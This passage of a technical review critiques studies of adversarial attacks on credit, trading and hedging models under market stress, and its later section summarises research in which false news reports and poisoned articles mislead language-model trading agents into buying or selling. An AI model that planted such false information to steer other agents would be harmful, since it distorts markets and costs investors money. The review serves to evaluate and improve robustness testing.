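Baviskar used loans that Lending Club made in 2014 and 2015. A loan counted as calm if the VIX was below 15 and as stress if it was above 20, which gave 166,027 calm loans and 100,976 stress loans. Loans made at levels in between dropped out. Each group then went through the same steps:

1. Train a LightGBM model on 80% of the loans. LightGBM is a tree-based model similar to XGBoost.
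2. Measure the model's performance on 2,000 of the remaining loans.
3. Attack those 2,000 loans with ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.1.
4. Measure the performance again.

To compare the two groups, Baviskar introduced the Risk Amplification Factor:

RAF = (AUROC lost to the attack in stress) / (AUROC lost to the attack in calm)

An RAF of 1 means the attack does equal damage in both regimes, and a higher value means it does more damage in the stress regime.

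| | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults among the 2,000 test loans | 348 | 364 |
| AUROC, no attack | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| AUROC under attack | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| Accuracy, no attack | 99.85% | 99.70% |
| Accuracy under attack | 59.40% | 61.55% |
| Expected loss, no attack | $157.12 | $161.80 |
| Expected loss under attack | $491.03 | $481.85 |

The attack reduced AUROC by 0.0446 in calm conditions and 0.0877 in stress, and the ratio of the stress drop to the calm drop, the RAF, is 1.97. Measured by accuracy and expected loss, the attack did slightly more damage in calm conditions. Accuracy fell by 40 points in calm conditions and 38 in stress, while expected loss rose by 213% and 198% respectively.

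The RAF is calculated from AUROC, so it has the same limitations. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a downturn that lowers only the defaulters' scores gives an RAF of 2.5. A downturn that lowers everyone's scores equally gives an RAF of 1, although the attack then adds nearly three times as many missed defaults as in the calm period. The RAF also depends on the attack budget, and Baviskar reports it only for ε = 0.1. If the budget is large enough for an attacker to completely reverse both models' rankings, both lose all their AUROC and the RAF is 1, whatever it was at smaller budgets.

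### A perfect score before the attack

An AUROC of 1.0000 means that nearly every defaulter had a higher risk score than every repayer. No lender can predict default that well from an application. In *FraudBench*, Zeng and colleagues got a PR-AUC of 0.308 on Lending Club loans without an attack. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.20. Niewzwaag and colleagues got an AUROC of about 0.90 on Lending Club loans, but that may be too high for a benchmark, because their models did markedly worse on loans from Prosper, another lending platform. Baviskar got an AUROC of 0.735 in a credit study dated five days before this one.

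Baviskar treats the perfect score as a noise-free baseline and attributes it to the "high separability of the sampled features", but it is much more likely that the outcomes leaked into the features. The public Lending Club file mixes application data with facts the company recorded later, such as the total a borrower had repaid and any money recovered after a default. A model given those fields can identify defaults without having to predict them. Nothing else would easily explain such a score, but readers cannot confirm the leak because Baviskar does not list the fields the models used.

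If the models used fields that don't exist until after someone applies for a loan, the attack may have altered those fields. The results would then show how easily someone could disguise a finished loan, which no applicant can do.

The perfect scores do not rule out the simple explanation that defaults are harder to predict in stress, although Baviskar argues that they do. A measure at its maximum in both groups cannot show a difference between them, but other measures do show one. The stress model made six errors on its 2,000 loans and the calm model made three. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.0023 in stress and 0.0013 in calm. Both models were nearly perfect before any attack, but the stress model was slightly worse.

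### A gradient attack on decision trees

PGD follows the gradient of the model's error, but a decision tree has no useful gradient because its score stays flat as a field changes, then jumps when the field crosses a split. If a tree splits incomes at $50,000, raising an income from $42,000 to $43,000 doesn't change its output.

Baviskar estimated the gradient by adding 0.0001 to each field in turn and recording the change in the score. Unless a split lies within that distance, the score stays the same, the estimated gradient is zero, and PGD does not change the field. This should make the attack very weak. Zeng and colleagues had the same difficulty with XGBoost and do not count gradient attacks on it as valid measurements of robustness.

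Yet accuracy in Baviskar's study fell by about 40 points, so some of the model's splits must lie very close to the true values. A leaked field could explain this. If the features include the money recovered after a default, which is zero for every borrower who repaid, LightGBM can place a split just above zero. Adding 0.0001 to the field then crosses the split, so the estimated gradient is large and the attack makes a repaid loan look like a default. The reverse is much harder, because a change of 0.1 can't bring a recovered sum of $500 down to zero. An attack on such a field would produce many false alarms and few missed defaults, which matches the study's results. Without the code, this explanation remains a guess.

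The attack budget is also unclear because Baviskar does not say whether the fields were on a common scale or which ones the attacker could change. In raw units, an ε of 0.1 would let an applicant overstate income by at most ten cents. If the fields were standardized separately for the calm and stress groups, the same ε would allow different real changes in each.

### Missed defaults and false alarms

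A lender cares most about how many defaulters get through. Baviskar reports false negative rates at three cutoffs, described as percentiles of predicted risk.

| Cutoff, as labelled | Calm, no attack | Calm, under attack | Stress, no attack | Stress, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0.9% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| 90th percentile | 2.9% | 7.2% | 5.5% | 9.6% |
| 95th percentile | 4.3% | 8.6% | 7.4% | 12.1% |

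Baviskar emphasizes the first row, where the attack added 4.1 points in stress and 1.4 in calm, a ratio of 2.93. In the other two rows, it added nearly the same amount in both regimes (4.1 against 4.3 points, and 4.7 against 4.3).

The percentile labels are almost certainly wrong. A lender that flags the riskiest 10% of 2,000 loans flags 200 of them. The calm group contains 348 defaults, so the lender must miss at least 148 of them, or 42%, but the table gives 2.9%. The label could be right only if many loans had exactly the same score at the cutoff. The 50th percentile label has the opposite problem. With an AUROC of 1.0000, the riskier half of the loans would include every default, so the lender would miss none.

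Fixed score cutoffs of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95 fit the numbers much better. At the first cutoff, a miss rate of 0.9% in calm conditions is three missed defaults out of 348, and an accuracy of 99.85% is three errors in 2,000 loans. Under stress, both counts are six. Every error at that cutoff was therefore a missed default, as one would expect if the cutoff were the usual score of 0.5.

The percentages behind the threefold increase represent few loans. At the first cutoff, the attack added five missed defaults in calm conditions and 15 under stress. At the second, it added 15 in both, and at the third, 15 in calm conditions and 17 under stress.

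Nearly all the errors the attack caused were false alarms, in which the model flagged a good borrower as a likely defaulter. With the first cutoff, the calm model flagged 49.9% of good borrowers under attack and the stress model flagged 44.3%, compared with none before the attack. In the calm group, about 824 good borrowers were wrongly refused and eight defaulters were wrongly accepted. As in Baviskar's earlier study, the attack pushed every score away from the borrower's true outcome. Accuracy fell further in the calm group than in the stress group because the attack produced more false alarms there.

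These rates imply accuracies under attack of 58.4% in calm conditions and 62.7% in stress. The reported accuracies are 59.4% and 61.6%, about one percentage point higher in calm conditions and one point lower in stress. Rounding is too small to explain these differences, so the two sets of results may come from different runs.

The attacked models miss much more similar shares of defaulters when they refuse a similar share of good borrowers. At the third cutoff, the calm model refuses 21.0% of good borrowers and misses 8.6% of defaulters. At the second cutoff, the stress model refuses 21.6% and misses 9.6%. Without an attack, both models could have caught every defaulter at that rate of refusals, so the attack raises the share of defaulters missed by 8.6 percentage points in calm and 9.6 in stress, a ratio of 1.1.

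Most of the large AUROC gap must therefore come from elsewhere in the ranking. Joining the published points with straight lines places about four-fifths of the gap among the highest-scoring loans, roughly those above 0.95. Under economic stress, good borrowers whom the attack had pushed into that region often outranked the defaulters there, but they seldom did in calm conditions. A lender using any of the three cutoffs would refuse all of these applicants, so their order does not affect its decisions.

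### Why expected loss rose

Expected loss depends on predicted probabilities of default, so false alarms raise it and missed defaults lower it, as in the earlier study. The tripling therefore came from false alarms, although Baviskar attributes it to missed defaults. Expected loss rose more in calm conditions because there were more false alarms.

The dollar amounts are also doubtful. Baviskar gives the average loss per loan as $157.12 but the average among the worst 5% of loans as only about 0.45, and an average over all loans cannot exceed the average of the worst ones. The $157.12 looks like a total for the 2,000 test loans, with one unit lent on each and 45% of it lost in a default, since 2,000 × 0.174 × 0.45 is 156.6. If so, the attack raised the average predicted probability of default in the calm group from about 17% to 55%. Baviskar's estimate of $3.34 million in extra losses on 10,000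 calm loans has no basis because it treats the total as a loss per loan.

The losses in the worst 5% of cases hardly moved under attack. Baviskar says this is because the attack shifts the average without changing the tail. A simpler explanation is that about 17% of the loans had scores close to 1 before the attack, so the losses at the top could not go higher.

### Two models in place of one

Baviskar describes the comparison as identical models in two regimes. The models had identical settings, but they contain different trees because each was trained on its own group of loans, about 133,000 for the calm model and about 81,000 for the stress model. The stress model could have lost more AUROC because of the economy, its smaller training set, or splits that happened to fall in places that were easier to attack.

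Attacking both models on both sets of test loans would help separate these causes. The difference would come from the model if the stress model also lost more AUROC on the calm loans, and from the data if both models lost more on the stress loans. The second case is closer to a lender's position at the start of a downturn, when its model was trained on loans from calmer years and the new loans have no outcomes to learn from.

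Baviskar suggests two reasons why stress might make attacks more effective. The first, which matches the earlier argument about how many applicants are within reach of the lender's threshold, is that risk scores cluster around it, so a small change can reverse a decision. The second is that models rely more on fields such as the debt-to-income ratio and recent missed payments in bad times, so altering those fields moves the score more.

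The study does not test either cause directly, but the false negative rates give a hint about the first. If the cutoffs are fixed scores, 12 of the 348 calm defaulters (3.4%) and 21 of the 364 stress defaulters (5.8%) scored between 0.5 and 0.95 before the attack. That is slightly more crowding in stress, as Baviskar predicts, but the difference is nine loans, and more than 90% of defaulters in both groups scored above 0.95, far from 0.5.

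### How precise the factor is

Baviskar says that the effect is well above typical measurement noise and consistent across multiple runs, but gives neither an error margin nor the results of the other runs. A standard formula, which James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982, allows an estimate of the error that comes from testing on a limited number of loans:

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₁ · n₀)

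- SE is the standard error of the AUROC.
- A is the AUROC itself.
- n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of defaulters and repayers.
- Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random defaulters both outrank a random repayer.
- Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that a random defaulter outranks two random repayers.

The standard error is about 0.008 for the attacked calm model, with A = 0.9554, 348 defaulters and 1,652 repayers, and about 0.010 for the stress model. The AUROC without an attack is so close to 1 that its error is negligible. The relative error is therefore about 18% for the calm loss of 0.0446 and about 12% for the stress loss of 0.0877. Their ratio has a relative error of about 21%, so a 95% interval for the RAF runs from roughly 1.3 to 3.0.

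The interval excludes 1, so chance variation in the sample of test loans is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the interval reflects only the variation expected from drawing other loans from the same months and scoring them with the same two models. It doesn't include how much the result would change with newly trained models or with different calm and stress periods.

Both kinds of variation can be large. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) measured how much a mortgage model improves, with no attacker present, when it takes economic conditions into account. On crisis loans from Freddie Mac, one of the two big US mortgage companies, the gain in AUROC ranged from 0.006 to 0.013 across five random seeds. These gains were about half to two-thirds as large as those on loans from the other, Fannie Mae.

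That study does not count the second set of loans as a test in a new regime, because both companies' loans went through the same crisis. By the same standard, Baviskar's 100,976 stress loans count as very few stress periods, regardless of the number of borrowers.

### Three volatile months in an expansion

The public Lending Club file gives only the month in which each loan was made, whereas the VIX changes daily. Baviskar does not explain which day's value decided a month's label. The stress months would be January, August and September 2015 using month-end values, or February 2014 and September and October 2015 using values on the first trading day. September 2015 counts under any sensible rule, since the lowest close that month was 20.14, according to *VIX in 2015*. October 2014 would not count under either rule, although *VIX in 2014* dates that year's peak of 26.25 to 15 October.

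So the stress group probably covers about three months, none of them in a recession. The US economy grew from mid-2009 until early 2020, and unemployment fell during 2015. After China devalued its currency in August 2015, the VIX rose sharply, reaching 40.74 on 24 August. Markets were already recovering a month later, according to *U.S. Markets Tentatively Stabilize in September* (2015), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research (OFR).

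Stock market volatility in a single month is also a poor guide to the conditions under which a loan is repaid, because Lending Club's borrowers had three or five years to pay. Month-end values put a loan from July 2015 in the calm group (12.12) and one from August in the stress group (28.43), yet both borrowers went through almost the same economy afterwards. The two groups' similar default rates, 17.4% and 18.2%, suggest that they faced much the same conditions.

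The groups may differ for reasons unrelated to stress. Under the month-end rule, all the stress loans date from 2015, while many of the calm ones date from 2014. Researchers usually keep only loans with a final outcome, which distorts the sample of recent loans more than that of older ones. Lending Club could also have changed its lending rules or its mix of borrowers between the two years. Comparing a few months with the rest of a two-year sample cannot separate such changes from the effect of the VIX.

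### The explanation-stability index

Baviskar also measured whether the attack changed the reasons for the models' scores. SHAP, a widely used method, divides a score into the contributions of the separate fields, for instance +0.10 for high debts and −0.05 for a long credit history. The Semantic Robustness Index compares these contributions before and after the attack and averages three numbers:

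- the cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions, which is 1 if they have the same proportions;
- the correlation between the two rankings of the fields by importance;
- a score from 0 to 1 from a large language model, which reads both lists as short written explanations and judges how consistent they are.

| | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Rank correlation | 0.89 | 0.64 |
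| Language model's score | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Index | 0.90 | 0.68 |

The three parts are less independent than they seem, because the language model is given the same contributions that the other two compare. Baviskar suggests monitoring a model more closely when its index is below 0.75, reviewing it manually below 0.65 and withdrawing it below 0.50. Under these limits, the stress model would need closer monitoring. Baviskar did not derive the limits from any data on failures.

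Baviskar proposes the index as an early warning because it fell by 24.4% while AUROC fell by only 8.77%. But the 24.4% is the difference between the attacked calm model and the attacked stress model, while the 8.77% is the difference between the stress model before and after the attack. Between the two attacked models, AUROC fell by 4.5%. Even this fall is on a different scale from the index's, because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance and the index has no such reference point.

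To serve as a warning, the index would also have to change before AUROC does. Baviskar measured each once, after the same attack, so the results cannot show which changes first. In practice, a lender could not calculate the index for a suspicious application, because the calculation requires both the honest and altered versions and the lender receives only the altered one.

### Stated limitations and the lack of a replication

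Baviskar acknowledges that the study uses one kind of attack, one measure of stress and one set of consumer loans, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, and that the language model's score depends on its instructions and biases. Baviskar also does not claim to have identified what causes the difference between calm and stress. The acknowledged limits do not include the perfect AUROC, the separate models or the difficulty of applying PGD to trees.

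A stronger attack could lower the RAF of 1.97, although Baviskar calls that figure a lower bound because other attacks might do more damage. A weak attack does give a lower bound on the damage in each regime, but not on the ratio between them. If a stronger attack reduced AUROC by 0.10 in both regimes, each loss would be larger than the one measured, but the RAF would fall to 1.

Nobody seems to have replicated the study or published code for it. It has a single version, submitted on 22 December 2025. Niewzwaag and colleagues came close to replicating it in September 2026, with attacks on Lending Club loan data that altered only fields an applicant could change. But they removed the month of each loan from the data, did not compare periods, and left changes over time to future research.

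A replication would be easy because the loan data and the VIX are public. It would need to exclude fields not known at the time of application and use an attack that works on decision trees. The loan data also goes back to 2007, so it includes loans made during an actual recession, although Lending Club was then too small to have made more than a few thousand.

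## Trading and hedging models in changing markets

Trading models take their inputs from a shared record of prices, orders and news. Any trader can change that record by placing an order, and almost anyone can add to it by publishing a rumour, so one false signal can reach every model that uses the record. A false income on a loan application, by contrast, affects one decision. An altered price can also be a real one. If someone pushes a share price up for a minute, others can trade at the higher price, whereas overstating an income does not make the applicant richer.

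The cost of moving a price depends on market depth, the number of shares that other traders are offering to buy or sell near the current price. In a deep market, even a large order hardly moves the price. Depth usually shrinks when prices become volatile, because traders who leave orders standing risk a sudden price move against them.

### Order books and the cost of an attack

Research on these attacks goes back to Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*. They attacked models that forecast a share's price from its order book, the exchange's list of unfilled orders. The models reduce the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices to one number, the size-weighted average:

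A = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Here pᵢ is a price and sᵢ is the number of shares on order at that price. A model uses one minute of these averages to predict whether the average will rise, fall or stay about level over the next ten seconds.

The attacker can add orders worth up to $100,000 in total to the book. The thinner the book, the more that sum can move the average price. Suppose the book holds 100,000 shares at an average price of $9.00. An extra order for 1,000 shares at $9.05 raises the average by about 0.05 cents and ties up $9,050. If the book thins to 50,000 shares, an order for 500 shares has the same effect, so the attacker needs half the capital. But the average of the genuine orders also moves more in a volatile market, so the same distortion may matter less to the model.

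The table gives the results for one type of neural network.

| Stock | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Average capital needed | Attacker's share of the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 36.6% | 7.2% | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| General Electric | 36.9% | 9.9% | $23,853 | 0.4% |
| Nvidia | 35.7% | 27.6% | $49,556 | 2.4% |

Before the attack, the models were only slightly more accurate than guessing, which gives 33.3% with three possible answers. The attack pushed two of them far below that. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered accuracy on Ford by only 3.4 points, so the placement of the orders mattered much more than their value.

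Nvidia was harder to attack than Ford, even though it had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume. An attacker can only order whole shares, and Nvidia's cost about $180 each, against $9 for Ford, so even the smallest possible change to the average was large and expensive. A thin market is cheaper to distort only if the attacker can still make small enough changes.

In these tests, the attacker knew the model and the whole minute of data in advance. Goldblum and colleagues also tried a more realistic attack, a fixed pattern of orders prepared on past data. On new Ford data, it changed between 10% and 40% of the eligible correct predictions to the attacker's chosen prediction, using orders that made up about 1% of the book. Some of the patterns resembled spoofing, although nobody had programmed the attack to spoof.

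The attack cost less than a dollar on average, because the market filled few of the orders and later price moves were as likely to help the attacker as to hurt. A single attack can lose much more, and this risk grows with volatility. If the market fills $24,000 of orders and the price then moves 2% against the attacker, the attacker loses $480.

The study did not compare market conditions. It used one month of data per stock from September and October 2019, and only the first hour of each trading day.

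### Changing the direction of a forecast

Traders often care more about the direction of a forecast than its exact level. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, designed attacks on the slope of a forecast. The attacks targeted N-HiTS, a neural network trained on 360 S&P 500 companies to forecast the next 20 days of prices from the previous 100. The attacker could change each daily price by up to 2% of the stock's median price.

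One attack doubled the forecast's average slope from start to end, from about 3.4 to 6.8 cents a day, while the average error rose only from $2.15 to $2.26. A conventional attack that maximizes error raised the average error to $3.38 but left the slope almost unchanged. A test that reports only forecast error would therefore make the slope attack look nearly harmless. A second neural network, trained to recognize prices altered in this way, was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

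The attacker in this study has full access to the model and can rewrite months of price history. Traders cannot change that history by placing orders, so the results apply to tampering with stored data, where market depth does not affect the cost of an attack.

Luszczynski did not compare market conditions either. The attacks used the first 300 days of each test stock's data, chosen because the model's average error was low there ($2.15, against $4.11 over the full period). The percentage error was slightly higher on those days (3.8%, against 3.5%), so the low dollar error probably reflects lower share prices and not a calmer market. For most stocks, the 300 days would run from May 2015 to about July 2016. That period includes the August 2015 jump in volatility, so the same data could be used to compare calm and stressed markets.

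### Hedging and the Wasserstein ball

A bank that sells an option promises a payout that depends on a share's future price. To offset the risk, it hedges by buying and selling the share until the option expires. In deep hedging, a neural network decides how many shares to hold each day, and the bank's profit is

p₀ + Σ hₜ · (Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ) − P

- p₀ is what the customer paid for the option.
- hₜ is the number of shares held on day t.
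- Sₜ is the share price.
- P is the payout.

A deep hedging network usually learns from simulated price paths, and it can hedge badly if the real market behaves differently. This mismatch is called misspecification. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) tests for it by attacking the whole distribution of paths. The attacker can choose any distribution in a Wasserstein ball, which contains all distributions within a given transport distance of the data. The transport distance is the smallest average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

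In practice, the attack moves each of the N training paths Xₙ to a new path X̂ₙ, subject to

( 1/N · Σ d(Xₙ, X̂ₙ)ᵖ )^(1/p) ≤ r

Here d is the largest price change on any day of the path, r is the radius of the ball, and p sets how heavily large changes count. With 100 paths, a radius of 0.1 and p = 2, the attacker can move every path by 0.1, or move one path by 1.0 and leave the rest alone. In the limit as p goes to infinity, no path may move by more than r, which is the usual ε rule.

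Testing over the ball covers both manipulation and misspecification because the ball limits how far the paths move, whatever the cause. A trader who nudges prices and a simulator with slightly wrong volatility both produce paths close to the original ones. If both resulting distributions lie inside the ball, the worst loss over the ball is at least as large as the loss from either, so the bank does not need to know which problem it faces.

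The network also trades at the altered prices, and the option's payout depends on them, so the test represents a market that really moves differently. It does not cover a corrupted data feed, where the network sees one price and trades at another. The test is probably too pessimistic about manipulation, because the attack uses the whole price path, including its end, to decide how to change the beginning.

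He and colleagues attacked a network trained on the Heston model, a simulator in which volatility varies randomly. The table shows the average loss in the worst outcomes for this network and for one trained adversarially at a radius of 0.1. The two columns come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| Radius of the attack | Standard training | Adversarial training |
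|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| 0.05 | 2.14 | 2.11 |
| 0.1 | 2.45 | 2.25 |
| 0.3 | 4.58 | 3.12 |
| 0.5 | 8.07 | 4.32 |

At a radius of 0.05, the standard network's loss rose by 11%, even though the autocorrelation of the paths (how closely each price follows earlier ones) changed by less than 0.005. A bank that checks its simulator by comparing such statistics with real prices could miss a difference that affects its hedge.

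### Hedging in shifted and stressed markets

The researchers then removed the attacker and changed the market. They drew 100 new sets of simulator parameters, with each parameter within 10% of its original value, and tested the networks on a million new paths. Much as in the unchanged market, the advantage of adversarial training depended on the amount of data. With 5,000 training paths, the average loss was 2.86 after adversarial training and 6.21 after standard training. With 100,000 paths, the losses were almost equal, at 1.947 and 1.950.

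Adversarial training thus seems to have helped mainly by making up for scarce data. That could still be valuable in finance, where records of real crises are short. But the benefit also depends on the market model. In a simpler simulator with constant volatility, adversarial training reduced the loss by only about 0.1%, even with 5,000 paths.

To test hedging on real prices, He and colleagues trained networks on simulated data that matched the 250 days before 8 March 2020. They then used the networks to hedge options on five large US companies from 9 March, during the pandemic crash. With standard training, the loss on Microsoft was 4.34, with the share price scaled to 10. Adversarial training reduced that loss to 0.56 and also reduced the losses on the other four stocks. These figures leave out what customers paid for the options, so they overstate the bank's losses.

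One price path per stock is very little evidence, so the researchers also used 300 overlapping 30-day paths per stock from March 2020 to September 2021. Adversarial training lowered the measured risk by 8% to 42%, depending on the stock. However, the period contains at most 13 non-overlapping paths per stock, and the results combine the crash with the long recovery.

He and colleagues repeated both tests with training data that covered the range of conditions since 2008. On the single path from the crash, this broader data improved the standard network's result for all five stocks. Over the longer period, it increased the risk for four of the five, and adding adversarial training increased it by a further 1% to 5%. They suggest that the old ranges no longer matched the market. Another possible reason is that preparing for a crisis makes a hedge less efficient in calmer times, but the two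 tests use different measures, so they cannot show which explanation is correct.

The tests on real prices did not include an attacker, so they show how the networks performed when the market changed on its own. The losses under attack come only from simulated markets.

### Trading agents that read the news

Some trading systems now use large language models to read prices and news and decide whether to buy, sell or hold. Three studies from 2026 test how easily false information misleads these models. The models tested are no longer the strongest available, so the exact rates at which they were misled may not apply to newer ones.

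*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models trade cryptocurrencies on four versions of past price data: the original, one with random noise, one with false trends, and an "adversarial" one with false signals aimed at common trading rules. The alterations were not tailored to the model being tested, as they would be in an optimized attack like PGD, so a model that did well on them could still fail against an attacker who studied it.

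Seven of the models scored between 32 and 34 out of 100 in every version. They probably hardly traded, so they had little to lose from false prices. One active model, Gemma3-27B, scored 62.7 on the original data and 34.2 with random noise. Its overall score implies an average of about 55 in the other two versions, although the benchmark's designers meant those to be harder. With only six trading tasks, such differences may be partly due to chance.

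In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested a trading agent against an attacker who could only post text that the agent would read as news. The agent, built on the small model GPT-4o-mini, made decisions about 15 US stocks. False information changed its decision in about 62% of runs, compared with 14% for text that tried to give it new instructions. The agent's task is to act on news, so a false report can work without making the agent break its instructions. The attacks were sensitive to wording, and small changes cut one false report's success rate from 100% to 0%. Five of the strongest attacks changed the decisions of GPT-5, a larger reasoning model, in 45% of cases.

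Success also depended on what the agent was about to do.

| Type of false information | Agent about to hold (10 stocks) | Agent about to buy (5 stocks) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| False technical indicators | 91% | 12% | 65% |
| False reports of specific events | 69% | 100% | 79% |

Suppose the market changes so that the agent wants to buy ten of the stocks and hold five. If the rates in the first two columns stay the same, the attack using false indicators will look much weaker, with its average falling from 65% to 38%, and the attack using false events will look stronger, with its average rising from 79% to 90%.

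Such changes can happen quickly. On one test date the agent was set to hold Tesla and Amazon, and on another it was set to buy both. However, the rates may not stay the same, because the stocks being compared also differ in size, industry and how much the model has learned about them.

When the agent already owned a stock, none of the attacks in a smaller test succeeded. This was because the agent was going to sell anyway, not because it resisted false news. Wang and Saxena counted an attack as successful only if it changed what the agent would otherwise have done.

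A false report could do more damage in a stressed market, even if it misled no more agents, because each agent's order moves the price more when trading is thin. Wang and Saxena estimate that one misled agent places an order of about $16,000, which in a thinly traded stock moves the price enough to cost the agent $5 to $20. Their estimate uses Kyle's lambda, the price change caused by each unit of net buying. If the price moves in proportion to total buying and 100 agents react to the same report at once, the cost to each agent is about 100 times as large.

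### How the market changes the denominator

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested systems in which several language-model agents share the work of analysing, trading and managing risk. They used five assets and 61 trading days from January to March 2026. Their success rate counts only attackable days, on which the system would not have made the attacker's preferred decision anyway:

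success rate = days changed to the attacker's choice / attackable days

The attack in the table replaced a tenth of the news articles with false ones to make the system sell. The number of days changed is calculated from the published rates.

| Asset | Attackable days | Days changed | Success rate | Share of all 61 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 55 | 14 | 25% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 58 | 6 | 10% | 10% |
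| Nvidia | 57 | 8 | 14% | 13% |
| Tesla | 16 | 9 | 56% | 15% |
| Bitcoin | 39 | 12 | 31% | 20% |

The attack had by far its highest success rate on Tesla, but it changed more decisions on Apple and Bitcoin. The system's decision on Tesla was already to sell on 45 of the 61 days, which left only 16 to attack. In another test, the 100% success rate for Microsoft was based on three attackable days.

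Na and colleagues attribute the differences between assets largely to these unequal numbers of attackable days. A small number of days makes a rate unreliable but does not by itself raise it. The system's intended action on those days also matters. It was to hold on all 16 attackable Tesla days but to buy on 39 of Microsoft's 58, and turning a buy into a sell is probably harder than turning a hold into a sell.

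A change in the market can have the same effect on a single asset. For example, an attack meant to make a system sell might work on 10% of the days when the system would otherwise buy and 50% of the days when it would otherwise hold.

| Per 100 days | Wants to buy | Wants to hold | Wants to sell | Attackable | Changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50 | 40 | 10 | 90 | 25 | 28% |
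| Stress | 10 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 16 | 40% |

The success rate rises from 28% to 40% under stress, although the attack changes fewer decisions and the system is no easier to mislead on any kind of day. For an attack aimed at making the system buy, the denominator of the success rate would rise from 50 days to 90 instead of falling.

Na and colleagues also report how much an attack raises the share of all days on which the system makes the choice the attacker wants. This measure does not depend on the number of attackable days in the same way, but it is limited by how often the system already makes that choice. For Tesla, the increase could not exceed 26 percentage points because the system already sold on 74% of days without an attack. As with missed defaults, a tester who compares two periods should also publish the results without the attack.

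Market conditions can also affect how well a defence works. In one design, three analyst agents decide by majority vote. When GPT-4.1 ran the agents, false news made this system sell on 0.7% of attackable days but buy on 44%. On about 45% of the days when the attacker could aim for a purchase, at least one of the other analysts already recommended buying, so misleading one analyst could create a majority. The defence depended on the other analysts disagreeing with the attacker, and their recommendations change with the market.

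An attack can change a model's decision without changing its trades. In the backtests by Na and colleagues, a sell order has no effect if the system owns nothing, and a buy order has no effect if the system is already fully invested. The attack with the highest success rate, 97%, typically left the final value of a $100,000 portfolio unchanged, and its average cost was $43 per attempt.

When an attack changes a trade, whether the victim gains or loses depends on how prices then move. In a two-month simulation on six stocks, Wang and Saxena found that repeated false good news left the victims $1,309 better off on average, on starting capital of $10,000, because most of the stocks rose. One stock was the main reason the average was so high. The victims also took on more risk, and their largest fall from a peak deepened by 7.9 percentage points on average. In a falling market, the same purchases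 would have lost money.

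## Test procedures that allow for change

Market conditions can affect an attack's measured success in several ways at once, so a tester who wants to explain a change in that success must decide what to vary and what to hold fixed. Researchers have proposed four main procedures.

| Procedure | What varies | Data needed | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting by regime | The economic conditions | Dated records with outcomes from calm and stressed periods | How the model ages or responds to retraining |
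| Rolling tests in time order | The model's age and its updates | Several years of dated records with outcomes | Whether the economy or the model's age caused a change |
| Suites of shifted datasets | The data, with the model and the attack fixed | Several datasets with the same fields | What happens under shifts that the suite omits |
| Worst-case distributions | The data, anywhere within a set distance | One dataset and a chosen distance | How likely the worst case is |

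Splitting by regime takes the least work, because a bank can sort an existing test set by date. The result depends on where the tester separates calm from stress. Baviskar suggests that later studies replace the two groups with a continuous measure of stress. A tester could then plot each month's damage from an attack against that month's unemployment rate. This would use every loan and could show whether the damage rises steadily or only in extreme conditions.

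In a rolling test, the tester trains a model on records up to some date, then attacks it on records from each later period in turn, updating it between periods as the firm would. McFadden and colleagues did this with malware detectors and averaged attack success over three years using AUT. Of the four procedures, only this one measures the effects of ageing and retraining. But if attacks succeed more often in the third year and a recession begins in the same year, one rolling test cannot separate the effect of the recession from that of the model's age. Repeating the test from several starting dates helps, because the models are then different ages when the recession begins.

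There seems to be no suite of shifted datasets for testing attacks on financial models, although OODRobustBench provides one for images. A lender could build one from loans made in different regions and years, and add artificial shifts such as cutting every applicant's income by 10%. Artificial shifts are easy to create but have no recorded outcomes, so a tester who cuts incomes must also assume how many of those borrowers would default.

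Testing over a Wasserstein ball needs only one dataset, because the attack creates the bad conditions. The radius is hard to choose. One option is to set it to the transport distance between a calm period and a past crisis, so that the ball includes a repeat of the crisis. A ball that large also contains many distributions that no real economy would produce, so the worst loss may be far too pessimistic. If the distance measures only changes in the inputs, the ball leaves out concept shift.

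### Measuring stability without an attacker

A model's performance also changes without an attack, and a tester needs to measure that change to know how much damage an attack adds. *Credit Scores* (2024) tracks the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUROC − 1, for conventional US credit scores. It was above 0.7 until early 2011, dropped to about 0.69 and later recovered to 0.72. The Gini coefficient of the study's own machine-learning model rose from about 0.80 before late 2008 to 0.84 afterwards. The small decline in the conventional scores' performance came well after the recession had ended, so a tester who sorted loans by the official recession dates would have missed it.

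Lenders routinely check whether their applicants still resemble the people on whom they built the model. A common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

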